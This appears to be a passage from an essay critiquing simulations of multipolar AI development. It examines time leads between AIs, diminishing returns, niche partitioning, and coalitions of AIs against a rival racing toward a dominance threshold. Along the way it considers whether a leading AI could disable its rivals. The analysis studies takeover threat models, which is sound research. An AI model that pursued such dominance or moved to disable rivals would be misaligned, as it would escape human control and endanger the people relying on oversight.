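The follower reaches every level of capability exactly 0.094 units of time after the leader, so the gap in time never grows. The ratio of their capabilities grows so large only because both AIs are improving so fast that even a tiny delay corresponds to a huge difference in capability. If a unit of time were a year, the follower would be five weeks behind. The ratio doesn't show whether five weeks is enough for the leader to disable its rival, which is the question Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask.

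With diminishing returns, the same lead shrinks. If β is 0.5 instead of −0.3, the leader is only about 1 percent ahead after 15 units of time. ninjahawk argues that several AIs can last only if their growth has different ceilings and one of them can never reach the threshold. That condition seems backwards, because an AI stuck below the threshold would fall even further behind one that had passed it. Rough equality would last if none of the AIs could reach the threshold.

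The simulation also lets an AI grow without limit inside its niche, whereas a real radiology model would run out of scans to read and hospitals to pay for it. In the zero-overlap case, the two AIs take nothing from each other, so even the weaker one survives indefinitely. This is successful niche partitioning in the ecologists' sense, but it doesn't preserve any balance of power between the two AIs.

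ninjahawk tested coalitions as well, with less encouraging results than Millidge's games suggest. Eight AIs together received 88 percent of the resources, and a single rival received 12 percent. The rival still crossed the threshold first, because the eight split their resources and had only 11 percent each. They never attacked the rival or built anything together. If they had given everything to one member, it would have had more than seven times the rival's resources, but ninjahawk counts a full merger of that kind as just another way for a single AI to win.
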